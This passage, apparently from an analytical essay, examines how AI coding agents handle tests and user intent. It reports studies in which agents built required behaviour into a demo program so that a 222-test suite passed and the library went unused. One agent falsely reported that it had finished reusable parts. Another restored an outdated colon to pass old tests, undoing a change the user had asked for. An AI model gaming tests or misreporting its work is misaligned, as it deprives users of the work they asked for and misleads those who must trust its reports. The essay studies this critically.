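The developers may not have been the only source for the rest. Both conditions kept the project's shared test data and set-up files, which may have contained some of the answers. The best of three tests was also adequate about 9 to 10 percentage points more often than a single test, so the agents sometimes arrived at the developers' reading, whether by reasoning or by luck. With Codex, GPT-6 Sol produced slightly fewer adequate tests than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though it cost 4.9 times as much to run.

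The standard is also strict. Passing tests from Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 91% of the relevant faults on average. If a test needed to catch only 95% of them, this combination would succeed on 53.9% of requirements instead of 33.8%. A test that falls short may still follow a reasonable reading of the requirement. More searching might not help then, and the agent would need to ask a developer which reading was right.

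### When the tests become the goal

Outside tests only approximate what someone wants, and an agent that can run them repeatedly may start trying to pass the tests rather than do what the person wants.

*Building to the Test* studied this with two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers gave the agents a working data table written for one web framework and asked them to rebuild it for another, as a library that other programmers could reuse. A suite of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the old one. The tests had to run on a small demonstration program because a user can't click on a library directly.

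In six runs without access to the suite, the agents produced real libraries that passed 148 to 189 of its tests. The agents' own tests had missed the other 33 to 74 behaviours. One agent considered testing its work in a browser but decided its existing tests were enough.

In another 12 runs, the agents could run the suite while they worked, but saw only the tests' names and whether they passed. Eleven of these runs had a final score of 221 or 222, but in 7 of those 11 the agent had built some of the required behaviour directly into the demonstration, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they switched off the code for resizing columns in one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change in a Claude run with a proper library made 12 of them fail.

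The agents had enough information about what the user wanted, since the instructions in every run included a request for reusable parts. In half of the 12 runs, the instructions also described the suite as an aid and not the goal. All three Claude runs with this warning produced fully working libraries, but two of the three GPT runs did not. The third GPT agent never ran the suite, but it built a real library and scored 161. The study covers one task and two models, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

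The earlier argument about self-checks applies to these tests too. They are useful because whoever wrote them knew something about what people wanted, but passing them gives no information about what people want beyond what that person built into them.

Outside standards can also be out of date. In another chain from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the second request changed how a program printed certain names, removing a colon. Two of the project's old tests still expected the colon. While working on the unrelated fourth request, Claude Fable 5 noticed that these tests were failing and put the colon back. All 87 visible tests then passed, but the agent had undone the change the user asked for two requests earlier.

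The benchmark's hidden tests also have faults. A language model re-examined doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 failures, about 17% of the total, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No human checked those labels. The researchers say that the benchmark measures whether code passes a fixed set of tests, not whether it fits what a user intended.

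A written rule can fail more badly when people apply it somewhere new. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's decision unless certain kinds of documents are present. When Salas tried its rule on 30 invented cases prepared separately from it, the system blocked all of them, even the complete ones. The software had applied the rule exactly as written. The study is small and its cases are artificial, but the same could happen to a company that copied another company's rule for legal holds.

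### What the user can see

Even the person whose intent is in question can judge only what the system shows her, as with the ranked pictures of worlds in which a killing had stayed out of the news. Someone who tried the demonstration in *Building to the Test* would have seen a table that sorted, selected and resized correctly. One GPT agent reported 222 passing results and said it had finished the table's reusable parts, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and created no library. The user would discover this when another programmer tried to reuse the table.

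The administrator is in a similar position if the agent shows her a list of file names and dates. She cannot tell from "backup_0412, 143 days old" that the file belongs to the lawsuit, so she may approve all 300 deletions. If the list also showed which department each backup came from, she might notice the legal department's files. But the agent chooses what the list shows, and it has little reason to include the department if it thinks only a file's age matters. She could avoid this problem by opening the folder herself and choosing which files to inspect.
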